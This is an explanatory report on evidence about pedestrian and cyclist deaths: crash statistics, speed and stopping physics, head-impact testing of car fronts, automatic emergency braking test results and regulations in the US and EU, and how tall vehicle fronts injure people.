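# Vehicle design, automatic braking and driverless cars: the evidence on pedestrian and cyclist deaths

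## Pedestrian and cyclist deaths and how they are studied

Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and nearly three in ten of the dead were walking or cycling. Pedestrians and cyclists have no vehicle body, seat belt or airbag to protect them, so the outcome of a crash depends heavily on the vehicle's speed, the shape of its front, whether it brakes automatically, and whether a person or a computer is driving. Researchers study these factors using dummies, test tracks, police records, comparisons of streets before and after a change and, more recently, data from the miles driven by driverless cars.

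### Counts and trends

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 1.16 million road deaths worldwide in 2025, in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The death rate has fallen by 21% since 2011, but the number of deaths has fallen by only 9%, according to *WHO new data*, a summary of the same announcement by the road safety charity iRAP. In 2021, 274,000 pedestrians (23% of all road deaths) and 71,000 cyclists (almost 6%) died, according to Down To Earth's *Road traffic deaths declined overall but those of cyclists and pedestrians rose*, which draws on an earlier WHO report. Low- and middle-income countries have 92% of road deaths and around 60% of vehicles, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Most research on car fronts and automatic braking comes from richer countries, which have the other 8% of deaths.

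The European Union's final count of road deaths for 2025 was 19,350, which is 3% fewer than in 2024 and 15% fewer than in 2019 (European Commission, *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths*, 2026). *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 more member states had falls of over 5% than had increases. The newest shares for pedestrians and cyclists are for 2024, at 18% and 9% of deaths (European Commission, *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*). The pedestrian share is about 3,600 people. For cyclists, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), a campaigning research body in Brussels, gives an exact count of 1,926.

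EU pedestrian deaths fell by 30% between 2013 and 2023, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens. Cyclist deaths fell by only 8% between 2014 and 2024, according to ETSC.

Federal counts of pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from 5,494 in 2015 to a peak of 7,593 in 2022, then fell to 7,080 in 2024. Larger vehicles account for some of the rise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) that pedestrian deaths fell by a further 8% in 2025, to 6,529. Cyclist deaths rose by 4% between 2024 and 2025, from 1,103 to 1,148.

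*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of state highway safety offices, gives a second American figure for 2025 of 6,732 pedestrian deaths, down 7%. States tend to count about 2% more deaths than the federal database, because some include deaths more than 30 days after the crash, or in car parks and on other private land. Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian fatalities drop again but more needs to be done* (2026) puts the 2025 toll roughly 70% above that of 2009. The rise is nearer 60% when measured against the federal count for 2009, which was about 4,100. By either measure, the recent fall has reversed less than half of the increase.

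Relative to population, the US toll is about 20 pedestrian deaths per million people a year, and the EU's is about 8.

The only figures so far for 2026 are totals for all road users. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives an estimate of 7,770 deaths for the first quarter, down 4.3%. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460 for the first half, down 2%.

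### Where and when people die

The typical American pedestrian death happens at night, on a wide, fast city or suburban road, away from an intersection. In the 2024 federal data that Jackson and colleagues analysed, 76.5% of deaths came after dark. Arterials, the main through roads that also have shops and driveways along them, accounted for 63% of deaths, and local streets for under 9%. Three-quarters of the victims died away from an intersection, and 62% died where there was no sidewalk. About one in six died on an interstate or freeway, and many of these were stranded motorists, road workers or tow-truck drivers.

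Police recorded a driver as speeding in only 8.1% of the deaths. They surely miss some speeders, but the figure suggests that many drivers who kill a pedestrian are travelling within the speed limit.

The pattern of deaths also varies with age. Around half of the American victims under 16 or over 74 died at night, compared with more than 80% of those between 16 and 54. In the EU, 51% of the pedestrians who died in 2023 were 65 or older, according to NRSO. Older people are more fragile, so a collision that a 30-year-old would survive can kill an 80-year-old.

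In Europe, 53% of road deaths happen on rural roads and 38% in towns. Pedestrians, cyclists and riders of motorcycles, mopeds and scooters together make up 70% of deaths on urban roads, according to the European Commission. Pedestrians alone make up 34%, according to NRSO.

No change to cars could prevent every cyclist death. ETSC attributes 65% of EU cyclist deaths to collisions with motor vehicles, and 44% to passenger cars alone. At least 28% involve no other vehicle; in these, the rider falls or hits a kerb or a post.

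### Being hit, and dying once hit

Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up three quantities: the chance of being hit per mile walked or driven, the chance of dying once hit, and total deaths. Headlines report total deaths, which depend on both chances and on how much people walk and drive. A city can therefore have few pedestrian deaths because few people walk there, even if its streets are dangerous.

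A pedestrian's chance of dying when hit varies widely with the kind of crash. Jackson and colleagues found that 1.1% of American pedestrian crashes were fatal when the vehicle was turning, compared with 11.9% when it was not, probably because it was going faster. Of the crashes involving pedestrians crossing an expressway, 56.7% were fatal.

They also report that the fatal share of all pedestrian crashes rose from 4% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2024, and they suggest heavier vehicles with taller fronts as one reason. The share may well have risen, but the size of the change is hard to believe. Dividing deaths by the fatal share implies that pedestrian crashes roughly halved, from about 137,000 in 2015 to 70,000 in 2024. NHTSA replaced its crash sampling system in 2016, and its own estimate for 2015 was about 70,000 injured pedestrians. That would make the 2015 fatal share roughly 7%, and the rise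 to 10% would still be serious but less than a doubling.

The chance of being hit is harder still to pin down, since nobody has good national data on how many miles Americans walk.

Some studies measure the risk of being hit by a car, and others measure the risk of dying once hit. Laboratory tests that fire a dummy head at a hood provide evidence only on the risk of dying once hit. Counts of crashes per mile cover only the risk of being hit, unless they also record how badly people were hurt. Automatic braking affects both risks, because a car that brakes too late to miss a pedestrian still hits them at a lower speed.

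### Why speed matters twice

A faster car is more likely to be in a collision, because it needs more distance to stop, and the collision does more harm.

While the driver reacts, the car continues at full speed and covers *v* × *t* metres, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *t* is the reaction time in seconds. It then takes a further *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, where *a* is the deceleration in m/s². With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) covers 12.5 m before braking starts and 4.3 m while braking, about 17 m in all. At 50 km/h it covers 20.8 m and then 12.1 m, about 33 m in all.

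Suppose a child runs out 17 m ahead. The slower car stops just in time, but the faster one hits the child at 50 km/h, before it has begun to brake.

Reaction time matters in the same way. If the delay were cut to half a second, the car doing 50 km/h would begin braking after 7 m and hit the child at about 21 km/h. Faster reaction is most of the theoretical appeal of automatic braking and driverless cars, but it doesn't help if the sensor fails to recognise the child.

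Second, a car's kinetic energy (½*mv*²) grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times as much as the same car at 30 km/h. The risk of death rises even faster. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, fitted a curve to data from detailed German investigations of crashes in which the front of a car struck an adult. They estimated the chance of death at an impact speed of *v* km/h as 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09*v*)).

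| Speed | Distance to stop | Energy, relative to 30 km/h | Chance of death if hit at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| 40 km/h | 24 m | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 2.8 | 8% |
| 60 km/h | 42 m | 4.0 | 18% |
| 70 km/h | 53 m | 5.4 | 35% |

These percentages are lower than the ones on many road safety posters. Studies from before about 2000 gave much higher risks because serious crashes were more likely to be included in their samples and they did not correct for this. Studies that do correct for it still disagree. In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, used US crashes from the 1990s and estimated a 25% risk of death at 32 mph (51 km/h), three times the German figure. His sample included pickups and SUVs, which may explain part of the gap,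 and both studies relied on impact speeds reconstructed after the crash. Estimates of how quickly the risk rises with speed are more trustworthy than estimates of the risk at any given speed. On the German estimate, death is more than five times as likely at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h.

Impact speed is also often lower than travelling speed, because many drivers brake before the collision. On a road where cars travel at 50 km/h, impacts happen at a range of speeds up to 50 km/h.

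### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or step in briefly. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a Level 0 feature that brakes only when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. Pedestrian AEB can recognise people on foot, and some versions also recognise cyclists.

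A Level 1 car controls either steering or speed for long stretches, and a Level 2 car controls both, but at both levels a human must watch the road throughout. In this report, "driver assistance" means these supervised systems. At Level 3, the human may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as a mapped city in tolerable weather. "Driverless car" here means a Level 4 car, and the best-known examples are the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company. A Level 5 car would be able to drive itself anywhere a person could.

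For safety statistics, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4 automation. A human supervises a Level 2 car, so its crash record reflects both the human and the machine and does not measure how safely the machine would drive alone.

### Rates, ratios and intervals

Researchers divide crash counts by the distance driven, because the counts mean little on their own. NHTSA estimates that the US had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one every 91 million miles. Jackson and colleagues calculate 2.03 pedestrian deaths per billion miles, or about one every 500 million miles.

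Researchers can compare two groups by dividing one rate by the other. Suppose a driverless fleet has 4 injury crashes in 10 million miles, while human drivers on the same streets have one per million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 10 crashes over the same distance, so the rate ratio is 0.4, or 60% fewer crashes. With so few crashes, chance could easily have made the fleet's count 2 or 8. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.11 to 1.02. Since it includes 1, the fleet might be no safer than the humans. With ten times the miles and ten times the crashes, the ratio is still 0.4, but the interval narrows to between 0.29 and 0.54. It no longer includes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

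Pedestrian deaths are so rare per mile driven that it is hard to show that a fleet is safer for pedestrians than average. A fleet as dangerous to pedestrians as the average American vehicle would kill three in 1.5 billion miles on average, and would have about a 5% chance of killing none. A fleet would therefore have to drive roughly 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian before its record was good evidence that it was safer than average. Researchers instead use more common events, such as injury crashes, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern, though they may not.

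Comparisons per mile also have to involve similar driving conditions. There are far more chances to hit somebody in a mile on a busy shopping street at night than in a mile on an empty motorway, and a fleet that works only in cities drives few low-risk miles.

### Injury grades and missing crashes

American police grade everyone in a crash on a five-step scale: K for killed, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. An officer chooses the grade at the roadside, without an X-ray. Hospitals grade injuries by medical diagnosis, so the same cyclist's injury can be minor in one record and serious in the other. The definition of a serious injury also varies. *Cyclist Serious Injuries* (Bouwen, 2026) compared Belgian police records, which require at least 24 hours in hospital for a serious injury, with hospital data that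 include anyone who stayed one night.

Many crashes are never reported to the police. In some European countries, fewer than 10% of injured cyclists appear in police statistics, according to ETSC. Deaths are recorded much more completely, though the European Commission notes that Dutch police records undercount them by 10–15%. Hit-and-runs create a different gap, because researchers cannot study the shape or brakes of a car that is never found. In the United States, drivers fled after 23.8% of pedestrian deaths in 2024.

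Unreported crashes can badly distort a comparison between human drivers and driverless cars. Companies that run driverless cars in the US must report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order of 2021, including many minor ones that human drivers would not report. If police records hold only half of human drivers' injury crashes and a company reports all of its own, a driverless fleet that is as safe as human drivers will appear to have twice their injury crash rate.

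## Laboratory and test-track evidence on car fronts and automatic braking

Engineers test the front of a car by firing dummy body parts at it, and they test automatic braking by driving the car towards a dummy on a track. Unlike researchers who work from police records, they can keep the speed, angle and target the same for every car, so differences in the results come mostly from the cars themselves.

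### How impact tests work

When an ordinary car hits an adult, the bumper strikes the leg first. The body then swings over the front edge of the hood, and the head lands on the hood or windscreen about a tenth of a second later. A whole dummy lands a little differently each time, so technicians fire separate model body parts at a parked car. The heads are rubber-skinned spheres with an accelerometer inside, weighing 3.5 kg for a child and 4.5 kg for an adult. Technicians fire them at many points across the hood. They also fire a flexible leg at the bumper, with gauges that record how far the shin bends and the knee ligaments stretch.

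The main result of a head test is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = maximum of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × [ (1/(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t* ]^2.5

Here *a*(*t*) is the head's deceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of a time window, in seconds. The part in square brackets is the average deceleration over that window. The analyst chooses the window, usually no longer than 15 milliseconds, that gives the highest result. Because the average is raised to the power of 2.5, a short, violent stop gives a much higher result than a longer, gentler one.

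A head moving at 35 km/h that decelerates at a steady 100 g stops in about 10 milliseconds and 5 cm. Its head injury criterion (HIC) is 0.01 × 100^2.5, or 1,000. If the hood gives way by 7 cm instead, the deceleration falls to about 70 g and the HIC to about 570. According to a risk curve that Priya Prasad and Harold Mertz published in 1985, based on cadaver tests, a HIC of 1,000 corresponds to roughly a one-in-six chance of a life-threatening head injury. The HIC formula doesn't include rotation of the head, which can also damage the brain.

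Most of the engineering aims to provide those extra centimetres. Carmakers leave a gap between the hood and the hard engine parts beneath it, and they use hinges and supports that collapse when a head hits them. Where a low hood leaves no room for a gap, they can fit a pop-up hood. Sensors in the bumper detect the impact with the pedestrian's leg, and springs or small explosive charges lift the rear of the hood before the head hits it. An external airbag, which Volvo first sold on its V40 in 2012, covers the stiff base of the windscreen and the pillars beside it.

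Pop-up hoods and airbags work only if their sensors detect the pedestrian's leg in time. UNECE's *UN R127* (2026), a proposal before the United Nations body that hosts talks on vehicle rules, would add requirements for these devices, including definitions of deployment time and head impact time.

All of these designs offer less protection at higher impact speeds. If the head hits at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate to a stop over a distance *d*, HIC is proportional to *v*⁴/*d*^1.5. With the same crush distance, a head impact at 60 km/h therefore produces about five times the HIC of one at 40 km/h.

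### European limits and American proposals

UN Regulation 127, which the EU and many other countries apply, sets a legal minimum for new models. Laboratories fire the heads at 35 km/h, and the HIC must stay below 1,000 over at least two-thirds of the hood's test area and below 1,700 over the rest. The regulation now also includes a windscreen test area. UNECE's *Presentation on pedestrian protection and Y-category vehicles* suggests how to adapt the regulation to vehicles without a windscreen.

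Euro NCAP, a ratings body backed by European governments, motoring clubs and insurers, sets a harder test but cannot keep a car off the market. Its laboratories fire the heads at 40 km/h, which by the formula above raises the HIC by about 70% for the same hood. Under the scoring it used from 2023, a test point earns full marks for a HIC below 650 and none for 1,700 or more. The test area extends further up the windscreen than before, because cyclists' heads tend to land higher than pedestrians'. Since 2026, impact tests have counted towards a crash protection score and pedestrian braking towards a crash avoidance score.

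The United States has no legal limit of this kind. In September 2024, NHTSA (2024) proposed one, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 228, based on the UN's Global Technical Regulation 9. It would cover pickups and large SUVs, which made up nearly a quarter of American passenger vehicle sales in 2020. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 67 lives a year.

That is only about 1% of American pedestrian deaths. The proposed test simulates a pedestrian's head hitting the hood in crashes at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), according to CBT News' *U.S. agency proposes new vehicle design standards to reduce pedestrian fatalities*, but many American pedestrians die on roads where traffic moves much faster.

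NHTSA appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposed standard. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking, lists nothing after a second notice in November 2024. American officials have sometimes taken the stricter side. In 2021 they asked other countries to postpone a vote on an amendment to Global Technical Regulation 9 because American experts had concluded that it would weaken head protection, according to UNECE's *GTR 9* (2021).

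NHTSA has also tried to inform buyers through its ratings programme. In its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024), it adopted most of Euro NCAP's impact methods and promised to publish which new vehicles met a minimum standard, starting with the 2026 model year. It added pedestrian AEB to the programme soon afterwards. In September 2025, it postponed both changes by one model year (NHTSA, 2025). Carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its impact-test procedures, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In August 2026, NHTSA proposed a further two-year delay to its updated ratings for crashworthiness and the protection of people outside the car, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

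### Test scores and real injuries

Cars with better Euro NCAP pedestrian scores seem to injure people less severely. Claus Pastor (2013), in *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP pedestrian test results*, compared the scores with German police records. Pastor estimated that a pedestrian struck by a car with 5 points had a 0.58% chance of dying and a 27.4% chance of serious injury. For a car with 22 points, the chances were 0.37% and 22.9%.

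Johan Strandroth and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in Swedish records that included hospital diagnoses. Pedestrians hit by cars with middling scores had a 17% lower risk of lasting disability than those hit by cars with poor scores, and a 38% lower risk of the more severe kind. The difference appeared only on roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, as one would expect, because a hood that protects a head at 40 km/h can't crush far enough to do so at higher speeds.

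Neither study was an experiment, so cars with good scores may also have had better brakes or more careful drivers, either of which would make the fronts look more protective than they are. Still, records from two countries show an effect in the same direction, and it weakens at the speeds where it would be expected to.

The results may not carry over to the tallest American vehicles. *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (Mueller and Jermakian, 2026) examined pedestrians hit in Michigan between 2015 and 2024. Head and torso injuries from vehicles with high hoods commonly came from the grille, the headlights and the front edge of the hood, while head injuries from lower vehicles came mainly from the hood and windscreen. A pickup could therefore pass a test that covers only the top of its hood and not the part most likely to hit a pedestrian's head.

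### How automatic emergency braking works

For AEB, most cars use a camera behind the windscreen, and many add a radar at the front. A camera captures the shape of a person but needs light. Radar measures distance and closing speed in the dark, but it gives little information about shape, and people reflect its signal only weakly.

Software trained on labelled pictures then classifies what the sensors pick up as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or something harmless. It usually compares several images in a row before treating a detection as real, so that a shadow in one picture doesn't set off the brakes. This delays braking by a fraction of a second.

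Next the software tracks the person and predicts whether their path will cross the car's. It also calculates the time to collision, which is the distance from the car to the person divided by the closing speed. At 40 km/h, a pedestrian 22 m ahead is two seconds away. When the time to collision falls below a set value, the car warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond, it brakes. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, the system may also add braking force when the driver brakes too gently.

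Predicting what a pedestrian will do is the hardest part to get right. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 5 km/h into the path of a 1.8 m wide car travelling at 40 km/h, on course to be hit by the middle of the bumper. The pedestrian steps in front of the car only 0.65 seconds before the collision, when the car is about 7 m away. If the car began to respond only then, it would still hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h. To avoid the collision, the car has to begin responding while the pedestrian is still outside its path and could still stop.

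The dilemma is worse at higher speeds. At 60 km/h, the car has to start responding when the same pedestrian is still more than half a metre outside its path. Responding earlier saves more people who keep walking, but also causes more hard braking for people who were going to wait.

### What distance and delay do to impact speed

If the software recognises the danger when the pedestrian is *D* metres ahead and the car can't stop in time, the car hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *vt*)). Here *v* and *a* are the car's speed and deceleration, as before, and *t* is now the delay while the software confirms the threat and the brakes build up pressure. The table uses a deceleration of 9.8 m/s², about 1 g, which is close to the hardest braking a good tyre allows on dry asphalt.

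| Distance when the danger is recognised | Impact speed from 40 km/h, 0.2 s delay | From 40 km/h, 0.5 s delay | From 60 km/h, 0.2 s delay | From 60 km/h, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 25 km/h | 39 km/h | 54 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 8 m | 12 km/h | 31 km/h | 49 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 10 m | stops | 22 km/h | 44 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 12 m | stops | stops | 37 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 18 m | stops | stops | stops | 34 km/h |

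At 40 km/h, with 10 m to stop, a further 0.3-second delay in braking turns a near miss into a collision at 22 km/h. On the German risk curve from the previous section, slowing from 60 to 37 km/h before impact cuts the pedestrian's chance of dying from 18% to about 3%.

A longer-range sensor helps on an open road, especially at higher speeds. It doesn't help when a child runs out from behind a parked van, because the van hides the child from the sensor until the last moment. In that case only a shorter delay before braking or a lower speed can help.

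### Night tests and reflective clothing

Most American pedestrian deaths happen after dark, in conditions that daytime braking tests leave out. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested four cars at night and compared them with the 2019 versions of the same models. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road at 5 km/h. There were no street lights, and the cars used low beams.

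In 2019, none of the four cars braked for the dummy or gave a warning. In the new tests, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs (60%). AAA then repeated the test with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips, like those road workers wear.

| Car | 2019, night | 2025 tests, night | 2025 tests, night, high-visibility clothing | 2025 tests, day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
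| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

*Runs in which the car avoided the dummy, from AAA. The day column is for ordinary clothing.*

The improvement since 2019 is too large to be luck. The exact figure of 60% is less reliable, because it comes from four saloon cars with five runs each, and AAA tested no SUVs or pickups. Results also varied widely between cars. The Camry began braking about 13 m from the dummy and stopped every time. The Malibu braked in only four of its five runs, beginning 7 to 9 m from the dummy. It stopped with 1.2 m to spare in one of those runs and hit the dummy at between 11 and 35 km/h in the other three.

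Tesla's results depend partly on the test driver. Under AAA's procedure, the driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second of the warning, which slows a Tesla noticeably because the electric motor recovers energy from the wheels. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Model 3's automatic brakes never came on. The car missed the dummy by 14 to 22 cm in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two.

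AAA credits the misses to this motor braking. But at the recorded 0.2 g, a car needs about 31 m to stop from 40 km/h, and the warnings came when the car was less than 28 m from the dummy, so the dummy had probably just walked clear while the car was still moving. A distracted driver who missed the warning and kept a foot on the accelerator would have had less help.

High-visibility clothing made almost no difference on average, but the Accord did much worse with it. In night runs, the car responded to the dummy three times out of five when the dummy wore ordinary clothes and never when it wore the road worker's outfit. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference.

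Earlier tests make chance a less likely explanation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* in January 2025. Its researchers drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards a dummy in the dark, varying its clothing and the street lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it once. When the dummy wore reflective strips, the CR-V did not slow down.

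Two Hondas, in separate tests, failed to respond to clothing meant to make people easier to see. Bright strips under headlights may break up the human outline that the software is trained to recognise, though neither set of tests established the cause. The Camry and the Forester show that the problem is avoidable. Until other carmakers fix it, road workers and tow-truck drivers can't assume that automatic braking will detect them in clothing that makes them visible to drivers.

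### The American braking rule

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, a standard that would require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. The system must work for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph), according to NHTSA's response to carmakers' objections that November (NHTSA, 2024). On the test track, the car must not touch the dummy. The pedestrian tests include an adult crossing the road, a child running out from behind parked cars, and adults standing or walking in the lane. The fastest test is at about 65 km/h. NHTSA would run several of the tests in daylight and in the dark, using low beams and then high beams. The rule has no test with a cyclist.

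NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Those totals include people in cars as well as pedestrians.

Carmakers object most to the ban on any contact. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to pass a car that succeeds in, for example, five runs out of seven. It pointed out in its petition that the moment of braking had varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's own tests. This is a fair point, because a car travelling at 40 km/h that needs all the available distance to stop will hit the dummy at about 21 km/h if it brakes 0.15 seconds late. And a car that avoids the dummy 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of avoiding it in 20 runs in a row. To pass reliably, carmakers have to make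 their cars brake early enough to leave a wide margin.

The industry also objected to earlier braking. The Alliance argued that it would surprise drivers and cause following cars to run into them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Auto Industry Group Pushes Back Against the NHTSA's Updated AEB Rules*. The Alliance preferred the European standard, and its president predicted "unpredictable, erratic" driving under the American one, as Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered* reported.

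NHTSA rejected both requests in 2024. It argued that the law allows it to force the development of new technology, so it didn't need to show that every car could already pass. One tested vehicle, priced below the market average, had met the requirements, though the Alliance had pointed out in its petition that this vehicle did not avoid contact in every run of the hardest car-to-car test. IIHS had also tested vehicles approaching a stationary car at 70 km/h, and the share that avoided hitting it in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

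The Alliance sued in January 2025. Consumer Reports condemned the lawsuit and backed the rule in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*. The court paused the case that February while the new administration reviewed the standard.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, the systems on 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so it may change other parts of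 the rule too.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension unnecessary. The group points out that carmakers had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving carmakers more time to meet the braking rule for ordinary cars.

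AAA's results partly support both sides. At 25 mph, well below the rule's top speeds, three of its four cars hit a dummy in ordinary clothing at least once at night, so low light is a real difficulty. But the Camry avoided the dummy in all ten night runs, which makes it harder to argue that the technology doesn't exist. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car can have AEB and still perform badly in the dark.

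Even if the delay is justified, putting off the standard by two years would lead to about 720 more deaths, based on NHTSA's estimate of the standard's benefits. Those deaths would be spread over the decades that cars built in those two years stay on the road. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems without being forced to.

### Europe's mandate and the voluntary pledge

Europe's rules came earlier and are less strict. AEB has been compulsory there since 2022, according to The Drive's *NHTSA Shrugs Off Carmakers' Objection to Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking*. At first, the requirement covered only newly approved models and collisions with other cars. Braking for pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory for newly approved models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026.

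UN Regulation 152 sets the technical requirements. Its pedestrian tests go up to 60 km/h, but they are done in daylight, and at the higher speeds a car may hit the dummy if it has slowed enough. European drivers can switch the system off, although it comes back on when they restart the car. FMVSS 127 does not allow a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. Unlike FMVSS 127, the European rules cover cyclists.

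European regulators now want night tests too. Germany suggested them in September 2025, according to UNECE's *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). UNECE's *Terms of reference for a new AEBS informal working group* require the group that took up the subject to look at higher speeds and false braking as well. Its members agreed in Tokyo in November 2026 that pedestrian tests at night were a priority, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. They aim for new rules to take effect in September 2028, with a transition until 2030 or 2031. If both timetables hold, night-time pedestrian braking will become compulsory in Europe and the United States at about the same time.

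Until then, American buyers depend on what carmakers choose to fit. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would put AEB on at least 95% of their light vehicles. They completed the last stage, which covers heavy pickups and vans, in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

The promise spread the equipment quickly but set a very low standard. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The target in those tests is another car, so a system that never brakes for a pedestrian can qualify. IIHS says many current systems do much better, and partly credits the pedestrian test it introduced in 2019 and later extended to darkness.

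### Streets and test tracks

Carmakers know the published tests in advance and can tune their systems to pass them. The jump from 10% to 56% in a single model year may reflect better braking in general, better braking in that one test, or some of each. Finding out which requires crash records rather than track tests, and those records show that pedestrian AEB prevents a much smaller share of crashes than the best track results suggest.

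AAA's dummy was the size of an average man and crossed a straight, dry road at a steady pace. Real pedestrians include children, people in wheelchairs and people who are running, stumbling or lying in the road. Rain and dirt on a camera can also make pedestrians harder to detect.

NACTO (2026), an association of American city transport departments, raised similar concerns about proposed ratings tests of automatic braking in reverse. It asked NHTSA to add darkness, bad weather, a wider range of skin tones and a target moving at 16 km/h, to represent a cyclist passing a driveway. Its concern about skin tone rests on a 2019 Georgia Institute of Technology study, in which researchers tested image-recognition models on street photographs, not the systems in cars on sale. The study doesn't show how large the problem is in production cars, which is a good reason to test for it.

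False braking is even harder to study on a track. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for it, but they can reveal only gross faults. If every car braked hard for no reason once in 100,000 miles, a test team could run its cars for weeks without seeing it happen. Yet Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so it would happen over 30 million times annually.

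## Crash records on vehicle height, shape and size

Impact tests measure how hard a car's front is, but not how high it stands. IIHS (2023) complained that NHTSA's proposed ratings tests would do nothing to curb rising hood heights. Researchers can study the effect of height by using crash records to compare people hit by tall vehicles with people hit by low ones. Most of these studies link taller fronts to more deaths or worse injuries, but the size of the effect varies a good deal between countries, and between adults and children.

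### How a tall front injures people

An adult's centre of gravity is at about hip level, roughly a metre above the ground. Hood height, measured from the ground to the hood's front edge, was 75 cm for the median car and 109 cm for the median pickup in the American crashes analysed in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025).

A vehicle front 75 cm high hits an adult's legs and tips the body onto the hood. A front 109 cm high hits the pelvis or lower chest, so the body tips much less and the torso takes more of the blow. The person then tends to fly forward or fall in front of the vehicle, which may run them over.

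Monfort, Hu and Mueller (2024) studied 121 pedestrian crashes in *Vehicle front-end geometry and in-depth pedestrian injury outcomes*, using reconstructions and records of which part of the vehicle caused each injury. Pedestrians had worse injuries when the hood was higher, especially if the front was also blunt. The extra harm came from injuries to the torso and hips and from being thrown forward.

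In their 2026 study of Michigan crashes, Mueller and Jermakian grouped vehicles by comparing the hood height with the pedestrian's estimated hip and waist heights. This is sensible because a hood that reaches a tall man's hip may reach a short woman's ribs. A tall front adds injuries to the head and trunk, and the tallest vehicles often injured legs as well, even though their bumpers stood well above the knee.

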